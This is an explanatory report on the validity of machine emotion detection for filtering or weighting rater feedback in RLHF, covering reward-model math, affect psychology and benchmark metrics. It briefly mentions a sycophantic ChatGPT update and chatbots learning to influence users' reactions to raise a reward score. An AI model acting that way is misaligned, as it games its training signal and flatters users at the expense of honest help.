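# Validity of Machine Emotion Inference in AI Feedback and Oversight

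## How emotion detectors work and where they enter AI feedback

Affect detection, or emotion inference, means automatically inferring a person's emotion or mood from their face, voice, bodily signals or writing. Engineers have built it for driver monitoring, pain assessment, teaching and advertising. Developers could also apply it to sorting the human feedback they use to train and supervise AI systems.

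A rater is a person, paid or not, whose judgements of a chatbot's answers go into its training. When a rater swears at the chatbot and marks its answer as bad, it is unclear whether the mark should count in full, count for less or be discarded. The answer may have been dreadful, and the swearing a sign that the rater meant the mark, or the rater might have been at the end of a long shift and ready to swear at anything. A working anger detector would show that the rater was angry, but not why. Anyone thinking of installing one therefore needs to know what such software measures and what happens to the mark after the rater submits it.

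### From a rater's mark to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. To create a preference label, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers have often reduced this rating to a win or loss before training, which removes the difference between a mild preference and a strong one.

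The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead about 0.88. For each label, training shifts the scores to reduce the loss, −log P(winner beats loser). The shift is proportional to 1 − P, so it is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. If A leads by two points and a rater picks B, perhaps out of anger, that label shifts the scores about seven times as much as a label that picks A.

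In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert's *Lecture 1* calls the reward model "a proxy, not ground truth". Training methods have changed since OpenAI made this one standard in 2022. Other AI models now supply much of the feedback, some methods train on the pairs without a separate reward model, and developers do more of the training on tasks where software can check the answer.

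The swearing rater, though, gave one mark to one answer, without comparing it to another. Some algorithms can train on single marks like this, and companies also use them as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to its other reward signals for an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

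### Feedback that nobody meant to give

Asking people for ratings interrupts them, so developers also collect implicit feedback, which is evaluation inferred from what people do while using a system. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) work with clicks, copies and skips. These signals contain no definite negatives, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may have had no need to copy it.

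In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort the messages people send after an answer into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, then prompted a language model to do the same at scale.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, applied the idea to software engineers working with a coding assistant. "No, revert it" is explicit rejection, rephrasing the same request is implicit rejection, and moving straight on to a new request is implicit approval. The prompted model classed 76.6% of the engineers' turns, excluding opening requests, as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. People who get what they want tend to get on with their work. *DRIFT* (2025) also reports more dissatisfaction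 (12%) than satisfaction (5%) in a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. Roughly 85% of the engineers' turns that expressed a view were negative, so a rule that discards unhappy reactions affects most of the usable signal.

The Qwen Team's prompt also requires a separate judgement of whether the criticism was fair. If the assistant did exactly what the engineer asked and the engineer rejected it, the record shows a negative attitude and an unreasonable user. Neither entry is an emotion, since a person can type "no, revert it" calmly. Systems like these infer approval, which is narrower than feeling, but they sit where an emotion detector would go in the pipeline.

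### How developers build a detector

Emotion detectors work from photographs or video of the face, recordings of the voice, text, or bodily measurements such as heart rhythm, skin conductance or the brain's electrical activity. Text is easy to obtain in AI feedback because the rater has usually typed something already.

Software that infers emotion from faces often measures facial movement first. The Facial Action Coding System, devised by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, breaks this movement down into action units, each produced by particular muscles. Action unit 6 raises the cheeks, and action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an open toolkit for analysing faces, estimates the strength of each unit on a scale from 0 to 5. These measurements describe movement, and getting from a raised cheek to "happy" takes a further inference,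 usually based on labels.

The emotion labels in training data rarely come from the person shown or heard in the example. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) reports that in IEMOCAP, a widely used dataset of emotional speech, three annotators label each utterance and the majority label is used. If two hear frustration and the third hears sadness, the label is frustration and doesn't show the disagreement. Hiring several annotators per example costs money, and some training sets use a model to produce the labels instead. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several of these, made with some human help or none, in their survey of newer methods, *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*.

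Developers then train a classifier on the labelled examples. The classifier takes in pixels, sound or words and produces a score for each emotion, and training adjusts its weights until the scores fit the labels. Its output is therefore a prediction of how those annotators would have labelled the input.

The newer method skips that training and describes the task to a large language model in a prompt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave several models screenshots of social media posts, a list of 27 emotions with definitions, and much the same instructions they gave human annotators. This method takes an afternoon and needs no budget for labelling training data, but it is harder to tell whose idea of anger the model applies.

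A detector's output may be a category, such as anger, joy or neutral, or a position on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is) and arousal (how calm or activated it is). Both scales typically run from −1 to 1. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025) gives the example of anger and excitement, which are both high in arousal but differ in valence. A detector that measured only arousal could not distinguish a rater swearing in fury from one swearing in delight. In either format, the software usually produces a graded number, and a person has to choose the threshold at which that number counts as "angry".

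### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is what a person experiences, expressed emotion is what she shows or means to show, and perceived emotion is what observers think she feels. The three can differ even when nobody is lying or careless. For example, an airline passenger feels relief when a chat agent tells her that her rebooking has gone through. She types an effusive thank-you, which expresses gratitude, and someone who reads the transcript a month later labels the message as joy.

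In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) compared participants' own emotion labels for customer-service chats with those of outside annotators. The 179 participants thought they were writing to an automated agent, but a human operator typed its replies. Participants afterwards labelled the emotions in their own first conversation. Where they reported relief, outside annotators were more likely to choose gratitude or joy.

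Researchers usually measure felt emotion by asking people, so the wording of the question matters. Li and colleagues asked 123 people which emotions their own posts expressed, and treated the answers as a record of private states. But someone who wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day could truthfully select joy.

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising a displayed expression from inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion or pain. A system's training labels are a better guide to which of these it does than its output format, since a valence score can describe either a face or a state of mind. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) treats self-reports as a record of internal experience and other people's labels as a record of how the emotion looks from outside. A classifier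 trained on annotators' labels therefore predicts perceived emotion, whatever the product is called.

### Four things to do with an anger score

Suppose a detector gives the swearing rater an anger score of 0.8. The developer can filter the mark, weight it, route it to someone for review, or turn the score itself into a reward. Filtering and weighting are easiest to see in the loss. Give each label i a weight w and train on the sum

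Σ wᵢ × (−log P(winnerᵢ beats loserᵢ)).

Ordinary training sets every w to 1, while a filter sets w to 0 whenever the anger score passes the threshold. Kongsilp (2026) built something similar for approval in *Learning through Discernment*, where a separate model classifies each user's reaction to an AI agent's work and the agent learns nothing from reactions in the "unclear" class. A developer who filters on anger relies on the detector being right about individual cases, because nobody reviews a deleted mark. The developer also assumes that a mark made in anger is worse than no mark. The detector's errors need to fall evenly across users as well, because if it mistakes a blunt way of writing for anger, blunt writers' marks will be left out of training.

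Weighting keeps each mark but changes how much it counts. Kongsilp's agent gives a lukewarm acceptance half weight. *The Verification Horizon* tests a scheme that multiplies the loss by 1.2 on text that users approved of and by 0.8 on text that they rejected. Detector errors do less damage under weighting than under deletion, but weighting requires more precision. Marks with an anger score of 0.8 must be less trustworthy than marks with a score of 0.4, and the developer has to know by how much. The detector doesn't provide that information, so someone has to measure how the accuracy of the marks changes as the anger score rises.

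Routing sends the mark, or the whole conversation, to a person or to some other process. It can tolerate more false alarms than filtering because a reviewer can restore the mark. But every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and cases the detector misses get no review. Routing also depends partly on the reviewer having something the detector lacked, such as the full conversation, knowledge of the subject, or a chance to ask the rater, because a reviewer who sees only the same swear word is guessing too.

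Using detected emotion as the reward requires the strongest assumptions. The method itself can be very simple. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the user's next message contribute −1, words such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1, and the total updates the system's running estimate of that user's preferences. A developer who trains a chatbot on such a score assumes that making users look pleased is the goal, or close to it. But users can also look pleased with a bad response. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised chatbots for going along with requests that should have been refused. Kongsilp gives "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as an example of a reaction to a failed attempt, and an early version of the classifying model scored it as full praise.

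The developer also assumes that the detector stays accurate while training pushes the chatbot towards whatever raises the score. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this pressure widens the gap between any stand-in measure and what people wanted. Kongsilp froze the classifying model so that the agent could not alter it, but a chatbot can still learn to influence users' reactions.

### Reliability and validity

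Reliability means that the same input gets the same answer from different annotators, or from the same detector on different days. Labat and colleagues measured agreement among their three outside annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.61 for emotion labels overall. It was 0.96 for gratitude, presumably because "thank you" is easy to recognize, and 0.07 for relief.

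Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. A fairly reliable score can still have poor construct validity. When Labat and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with those of the customers who wrote the messages, alpha averaged 0.21, far below the annotators' agreement with one another. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes a cruder case, an art installation whose screen shows visitors a percentage beside the word "Happy". The percentage is an object detector's confidence that a person is standing there, and the artist added the word, so the number doesn't measure happiness however steady it is.

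A detector's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. A detector could accurately measure how angry a message sounds to strangers but be a poor measure of how angry its writer was. The developer with the swearing rater may need neither measurement, because the developer is trying to find out whether the mark is wrong.

Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction beyond information that is already available and easier to get. For the rater who swore, that information includes the swear word itself, the seconds spent reading the answer, the hour of the shift, and how often other raters have agreed with this one before. A developer could use these to predict whether a second rater would overturn the mark, then add the anger score and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, the detector has no incremental validity for this job, even if it recognises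 anger perfectly.

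## Deciding whether a rater's emotion is an error or information

Even with a perfect anger detector, the developer would still need to know why the swearing rater was angry. If her landlord rang during her break, some of that anger may have affected her judgement of an answer that didn't cause it. Her anger is fairly good evidence of the answer's quality if she is angry because the chatbot invented a court case and then insisted it was real.

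Psychologists would call her anger at the landlord incidental and her anger at the invented court case integral. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines integral affect as feeling that comes from considering the thing a person is judging, and incidental affect as feeling from any other source. In the paper's example, someone is eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker holds out a photograph of a starving child. Pity for the child and pleasure in the sunshine combine into one overall feeling, and both influence the decision to give. A detector can at best measure the combined feeling. Even a more accurate detector couldn't separate the two parts, because they differ in what caused them.

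### How a mood gets into a judgement

The best-known evidence that incidental feeling distorts judgement comes from two experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983 and revisit in *Mood as Information* (2003). In one, students sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in great detail. The experimenters had told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, and others that it tended to make people elated. The students then rated their satisfaction with life. Sad memories lowered the ratings, but had little effect on students who could blame the room for how they felt.

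In the other experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked the same sort of question. Students reported more satisfaction on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people judge a thing partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and take whatever feeling they happen to have as the answer, but stop relying on that feeling once they notice where it came from. On this account, a rater with a headache may mark down a decent answer without deciding to be harsh.

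The weather result has not held up well. The reported effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) compares this with a gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. He cites an analysis of 90,000 Australian survey responses that found basically no weather effect, and another of a million Americans that found none, even on days with unusual weather for the season. Schwarz objected that the original study was about people misattributing their mood, and that the large surveys never measured mood. Simonsohn says the failure doesn't refute the theory. But the failure does remove the most memorable evidence for a large effect.

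Later studies that manipulated or measured mood directly have had mixed results. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes an experiment in which researchers put people into good or bad moods and had them report on their working conditions, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all. Possible exceptions included job satisfaction and the complaint of having "too much to do", though with so many questions some differences could be chance. The job satisfaction result is the most relevant here because judging a chatbot's answer is more like rating job satisfaction than giving a neutral report of working conditions. By contrast, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* followed people through daily life and found that their satisfaction judgements varied with their current feelings. The study was correlational, so a good day could have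 raised both.

### Anger and fear push in different directions

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, argue that two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects on judgment, so a developer may not be able to correct for every bad mood in the same direction. They associate anger with a sense of certainty and control, and fear with a lack of both. In their studies, fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred gambles. Angry people's responses were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports the same contrast between fear and anger in a national survey of 973 Americans after September 11, including when the researchers induced the emotion.

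Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 online workers, more than the largest original sample of 601. They found support for the predictions about optimism in general, positive events and ambiguous events, but none for those about risky choices or negative events. The simple correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15, whereas the theory predicts a positive one. People prone to anger were also prone to fear (the correlation was 0.54), so any optimism specific to anger appears only after controlling for the other emotions, as Lu and colleagues planned to do. They measured how angry people generally are, whereas a detector estimates how angry someone is now. They did not repeat the fourth study, which induced emotions and was closer to a rater's situation.

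If some of this carries over to raters, a frightened rater might judge a chatbot's advice on mixing medicines too dangerous, and an angry one might let it pass. A detector that reports only valence would give both the same low score, and the developer would down-weight two errors that had partly cancelled each other. Detecting the specific emotion would help, but the developer would still need to know how much each emotion affects this kind of judgement, which estimates of one's chance of a heart attack don't show.

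### What happens to annotators over a long job

Studies of annotation are closer to the rater's job, though most of them track time rather than feeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also produced steadily longer runs of the same label, which is consistent with labeling without paying attention. The later batches overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines.

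The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. This drop looks like an effect of fatigue, but nobody measured fatigue. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, which could explain part of the 0.98. The students' speed, an obvious and easily measured sign of carelessness, had no meaningful association with agreement.

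In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found little change in the accuracy of paid online workers over time, though they had expected a decline. They examined about nine million image annotations made over periods of up to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% in describing images and from 88.1% to 89.0% in checking other workers' answers. A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

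This is good evidence that careful people mostly stay careful, but weaker evidence about whether their work suffers on a bad afternoon. Hata and colleagues averaged over each person's whole time on the job, so someone whose work got worse every evening and recovered every morning would look consistent. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, which a rater on a shift can't. And mood has less room to affect a judgment about whether a dog is catching a frisbee than one about whether an apology sounds sincere.

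Three experiments in *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* are a reason for caution about picking raters by how cheerful they seem. Workers whom the researchers had primed to feel happy did better on creative tasks, but workers who merely reported feeling happy did worse. An emotion detector can only identify people who are already happy, which is the group that did worse.

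### How a shift in raters could reach the chatbot

Even a small effect on individual labels could matter if training enlarged it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how this might happen. They start from the usual model of preference labels and let the scores depend on the rater's state s, meaning her mood, attention and self-control at the time:

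P(A beats B, in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

If a bad mood lowers a rater's scores for both answers by one point, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the expected label. The mood can therefore make a thumbs-down on a single answer unreliable without affecting a comparison. An emotional state distorts comparisons only if it changes what the rater prefers, for instance by making warm answers more appealing to her than brisk ones.

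Now let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer A when nothing has shifted their state. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give in a shifted state, and δ the change in probability that the state produces. The average over all the labels is

p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters (f = 0.2) and strain adds 0.15 to the chance of choosing A (δ = 0.15), the expected share of labels favouring A rises by fδ = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, because the new ones contain the same mixture. It would average out random moods that push some raters towards A and others towards B, but not a push in a common direction.

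The reward model then fits 0.53 instead of 0.50. Inverting the σ function gives the change in the reward difference between the two answers:

Δr = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = ln(0.53 / 0.47) − 0 ≈ 0.12.

The last stage of training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, with strength λ. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), so the extra reward multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(Δr/λ). With λ = 1 the factor is 1.13, which hardly anyone would notice. With λ = 0.1 it is about 3.3, so two answers that were otherwise equally likely end up at roughly 77 to 23. Real chatbots don't reach this optimum exactly, and a small λ also amplifies real differences in quality, so a modest real advantage for B would cancel the effect. Still, this amplification explains how three percentage points in the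 labels could become visible in what the chatbot writes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider raters whose emotional states are correlated because they share an employer, a schedule and exposure to disturbing material. Suppose 1,000 raters give one label each, in groups of n = 200, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 within groups. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, here 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The average shift is still 0.03, but it is harder to detect because the correlation makes the average more variable. Around an even split, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels and about 7 with 48. An auditor looking for a shift of three points might just find it in the independent sample and would probably miss it in the correlated one.

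All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their account a hypothesis and say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters. They guess that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that open with emotional acknowledgement, validate the user unconditionally and are slow to move on to practical help. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who may not be the people comparing chatbot answers. A direct test would require each rater's exposure history alongside her labels, and only the companies have those records. The hypothesis would be much less plausible if raters' preferences held steady over time after adjusting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

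Even if the hypothesis is right, an anger detector seems an odd remedy, because months of strain may never produce an outburst for it to detect. The formula also uses p₀, the preference in the unshifted state, only as a baseline, and the shift δ could in principle be an improvement. A rater who has had a dreadful month may know better than a contented one which reply would comfort a grieving user, or she may reward a reply that feels soothing over one that would help. The formula is the same in both cases, and a detector can't determine which raters' state the chatbot should learn from, so a person has to decide.

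### A simulation that assumes its answer

A developer could send each task to the annotator in the best condition to do it, instead of discarding labels afterward. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a system that scores the available annotators for each item by past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, and gives the item to the one with the highest score. She tested it on five datasets, including wine quality, breast cancer and handwritten digits. Adding mood and fatigue to past accuracy reduced annotation errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the accuracy of the trained models.

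Mortágua simulated three batches of 30 annotators, drawing their average accuracies from a bell curve around 75% and giving each annotator a mood from 1 to 10 that varied over the working day. She set accuracy to rise by 6% for every point of mood above the annotator's own average and fall by 6% for every point below it. Fatigue began at 50 annotations and went up a level with every further 20. Each level lowered accuracy by 2% in some runs and 4% in others.

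She got the 6% by cautiously lowering figures from other kinds of work. In one study she draws on, students were more productive at adding two-digit numbers after a comedy film or a sugary snack. After she converted the study's scale, the gain was about 8% for each point of happiness. That productivity measure includes speed, so she used a lower number for accuracy. She found no data on how much fatigue affects annotation and chose the fatigue values by judgement.

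The simulation is programmed to make annotators more accurate when they are in good moods. The selection system uses the same rules and receives the annotators' exact moods, so it picks the cheerful ones. The experiment therefore can't show that cheerful annotators make fewer errors, but it does show that the selection method exploits such an advantage where one exists, which is reasonable to check before paying for a trial with real people. That trial would also have to account for errors in mood detection and for the finding that workers who report being happy may do worse.

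### Whether an angry judgement should count

In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan gives reasons to resist treating emotion as a possible contaminant, as the argument so far has done. She argues that anger can be apt, meaning that something really did go wrong and the anger is in proportion to it. Anger can be apt even when it does the angry person no good, so people who urge the angry to calm down because anger doesn't help them are, on her view, leaving out whether it is deserved.

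She is writing about moral wrongs, and a chatbot's botched spreadsheet formula is hardly one, so the rater's state may be closer to frustration. But the argument here needs only a weaker claim, that a rater's feeling can fit what happened and, when it does, carries information about how badly the answer failed. A user who loses a day's work because an assistant deleted the wrong folder has more reason to be angry than one who got a clumsy paragraph. A filter that removed angry feedback would discard the first user's complaint and keep the second's, even if it detected anger perfectly. It would also teach people that they must sound pleasant to be heard, which is easiest for those whom the system already serves well. Errors in detection would add to this damage.

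People do regret things they said in anger, though, such as a furious email sent the night before. If the developer wants a chatbot that reflects people's considered preferences, the rating a person would give once calm seems the better guide. If Lerner and Keltner are right that anger brings a feeling of certainty, an angry rater would feel sure of her rating even if it was unfair, so her confidence is not a reason to trust it.

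The strength of this reply depends on what people take back. Someone who regrets an email often regrets the wording but still thinks the complaint was right. Waiting until the rater is calm can also lose information, since by the next day she may have forgotten exactly how the answer misled her. And people change their minds about marks they made calmly, so the useful comparison is how much more often the same rater reverses her angry marks than her calm ones, for answers that failed about equally badly. None of the studies above measured this. If the two rates were close, anger would be a poor reason to discard a mark. If she reversed her angry marks far more often, the developer would have a case for asking her again, and a weaker case for deleting her marks without asking.

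The same reasoning ought to apply to good moods. A rater who has just had happy news may give a mediocre answer too high a mark, and her feeling is as incidental as anger at a landlord. A developer who removes only the angry marks will discard some deserved low marks while keeping all the inflated ones, so the average mark rises without the chatbot getting any better.

Schwarz and Clore think people are less likely to misattribute anger than a bad mood, because anger is usually about something specific. They see more risk of misattribution once the anger has faded into an irritation with no obvious source. Västfjäll and colleagues expect the same, though they allow that the outlook anger brings, such as optimism about risk, may persist even when people know why they are angry. If this is right, a detector meant to filter out only incidental anger would flag the rater at the wrong time. It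 would flag her while she is swearing at the invented court case, but miss her irritation forty minutes later, when she is typing politely and marking down a good summary.

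## Reading the benchmark scores of emotion detectors

A company selling an anger detector usually quotes a benchmark score, say 80% accuracy. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 recorded clips, of which 800 are labeled "neutral" and the other 200 cover seven emotions. A program that always answers "neutral" would also score 80%, but it would never detect an angry rater. To judge the company's figure, the developer has to know what the benchmark contained and how its designers calculated the score.

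### How the common metrics count

Accuracy is the share of clips on which the detector's answer matches the label. Other metrics look at each emotion separately. For anger, precision is the share of the detector's "angry" answers that match the label, and recall is the share of clips labelled angry that the detector finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

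Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories, so an emotion with 20 clips counts as much as one with 800. The always-neutral program has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for neutral, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It finds none of the other seven emotions, so its F1 for each is 0. Its macro-F1 is 0.89 / 8, or about 0.11.

Real systems also score higher on accuracy than on macro-F1. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) report a speech system with 57% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.43 on the same clips.

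Weighted F1 instead counts each category in proportion to its number of clips, which raises the always-neutral program's score back to 0.71. Unweighted average recall averages recall across the categories, counting each equally. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0.125 on this measure with eight categories and 0.5 with two, so a score of 0.5 is fairly good on an eight-category test but no better than a constant answer on a two-category one.

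Detectors that place emotion on a scale need a different metric, usually the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the detector's predictions and people's ratings, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. If the predictions and ratings are identical, the CCC is 1. Suppose people's ratings of arousal on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, and a detector's predictions are always exactly one point too high. The ordinary correlation is still 1, but the CCC drops to 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), about 0.67. This penalty is useful when setting a threshold, because a rule that flags every clip the detector scores above 5 would flag clips that people rated just above 4.

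### Posed expressions and discarded clips

Some benchmarks are easy because the people in them posed their expressions. In CK+, one of the face datasets in Wu and colleagues' toolkit, 123 participants posed expressions that run from neutral to a peak. Two others come from web searches for emotion words, which presumably favour pictures that someone has described as angry or sad. Another consists of film frames.

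Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained models on natural podcast speech and tested them on acted recordings. Their best model had an average recall of 0.61 over four emotions on new podcast clips. It reached 0.81 on EmoDB, a set of acted recordings it wasn't trained on. But it reached only 0.62 on IEMOCAP, which is also acted, so acting doesn't always make a test easier. EmoDB's actors seem to have produced especially typical examples of each emotion.

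Researchers also make tests easier by discarding hard cases. RAF-DB holds about 30,000 faces from the internet, each labelled by around 40 people, but *Faces or Models?* (2026) notes that most research uses only the 15,339 images with a single label. With FERPlus, another popular dataset, researchers commonly leave out images that most annotators marked "unknown" or "not a face", as *SRE-FER* (2026) does. Leaving out images that aren't faces is reasonable, but leaving out faces that people couldn't read removes the cases a detector is most likely to get wrong. A detector installed on raters' webcams would still have to score those faces.

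Test builders may also remove clips that show little or no emotional signal. In *Social Signal Bench*, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) test models on signals such as frustration, hesitation and interest in recorded conversations. They kept the clips in which raters had marked no signal, which made up 47% of the video test, and found that removing such clips inflated the overall scores. People judging chatbot answers probably show very little emotion for most of the day, so a test without these clips would be a poor guide to how a detector performs during their work.

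The label "sad" on a video can mean that the people in it express sadness or that it makes viewers sad. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates expressed emotion from evoked emotion. Detectors for AI feedback need labels for expressed emotion, so a developer should check that a benchmark doesn't contain labels for evoked emotion.

### Results for speech

The 2025 challenge at Interspeech, a conference on speech technology, is among the more realistic tests of emotion detection from the voice. The organisers used MSP-Podcast, a collection of natural speech from podcasts, with each clip labelled by at least five annotators. The training data had 29,243 neutral clips but only 1,120 fearful ones, while the test had 400 clips for each of eight emotions. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 12.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

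The organisers' baseline system scored 32.9. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) came fourth of 166 entries with 41.8. The team had run out of time to train one of their five component models, and when they finished it after the deadline, the score rose to 44.0, above the best published result from the challenge. These systems score three times as high as guessing, so they clearly detect a real signal, but they also make many mistakes.

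The average conceals large differences between emotions. On Dutta and colleagues' validation clips, F1 was 63 for happiness, 56 for sadness and 51 for anger, but 26 for fear and 23 for contempt. An F1 of 51 for anger could mean that the system misses about half of the angry clips and that about half of its "angry" answers are wrong. One in eight of the validation clips was angry. If anger is rarer among raters, a larger share of the "angry" answers will be wrong.

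The test also excluded the hardest clips, those on which annotators reached no agreement. Feng and colleagues count 15,932 of them in the training data, about 19% of the total. Excluding them is hard to avoid if the score needs one right answer per clip, but it means that 44.0 describes performance only on voices that people could agree about.

Much of what these systems detect is in the words. Dutta and colleagues gave a large language model only automatic transcripts of the validation clips, and it scored 32.8 without any training on the task. Two models trained on the sound scored 34.4 and 37.7. Combining sound and words worked better than using either alone, so the voice adds information. But developers who already have the rater's typed comments should check how much a voice recording would add to their accuracy before paying for one.

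The challenge also had a contest for predicting emotion on scales instead of in categories. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, won it with an average CCC of 0.608, against 0.580 for the baseline. They scored 0.68 on arousal, 0.64 on valence, the scale on which a displeased rater would differ from a pleased one, and 0.50 on dominance, which is how much in control the speaker sounds.

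More recent results are broadly similar. *Audio System One Model* (October 2026) compares systems on MSP-Podcast clips, and the best reach an F1 of about 0.40, though the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the challenge because the clips differ. It also tests general-purpose language models that accept audio, without training them for the task. The best of these scored 0.31, and the probabilities the models gave were worse than their answers. The probabilities were scored against human listeners' votes, using the same −log P loss that reward models use. A program that ignored the audio and always gave each emotion its average frequency had a loss of 1.86, while none of the general-purpose models got below 2.10. On this evidence, anyone planning to weight feedback by such a model's stated confidence would do better to use each emotion's average frequency for every rater.

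Fifteen years of research have brought less progress than one might expect from the number of papers. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained 43 audio models, old and new, on German children's speech from the first Interspeech emotion challenge in 2009. With two categories, the 2009 winners had an average recall of 0.703, and combining the top 2009 entries gave 0.712. The best modern model reached 0.717. With five categories, the combined 2009 entries scored 0.440 and the best modern model 0.454. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose the best modern settings using the test results, which favours the modern models. Across all 43 models, year of publication barely correlated with performance.

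The results on the podcast data are more encouraging. The older designs had an average recall of about 0.50 over four emotions, where guessing gives 0.25, and the best newer models reached 0.62 and 0.65 after tuning. The 0.65 model had already trained on an earlier release of the same collection, so 0.62 is the safer figure, but it is still a real improvement. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute part of the newer models' advantage to detecting what people say as well as how they say it, which fits the transcript result above.

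### Results for video

Headline scores are much higher on video. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 79.4 on MER-UniBench, a widely used collection of nine tests. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.9 with a different model. A buyer comparing 79 for video with 44 for speech might conclude that a camera nearly doubles the quality of the detector.

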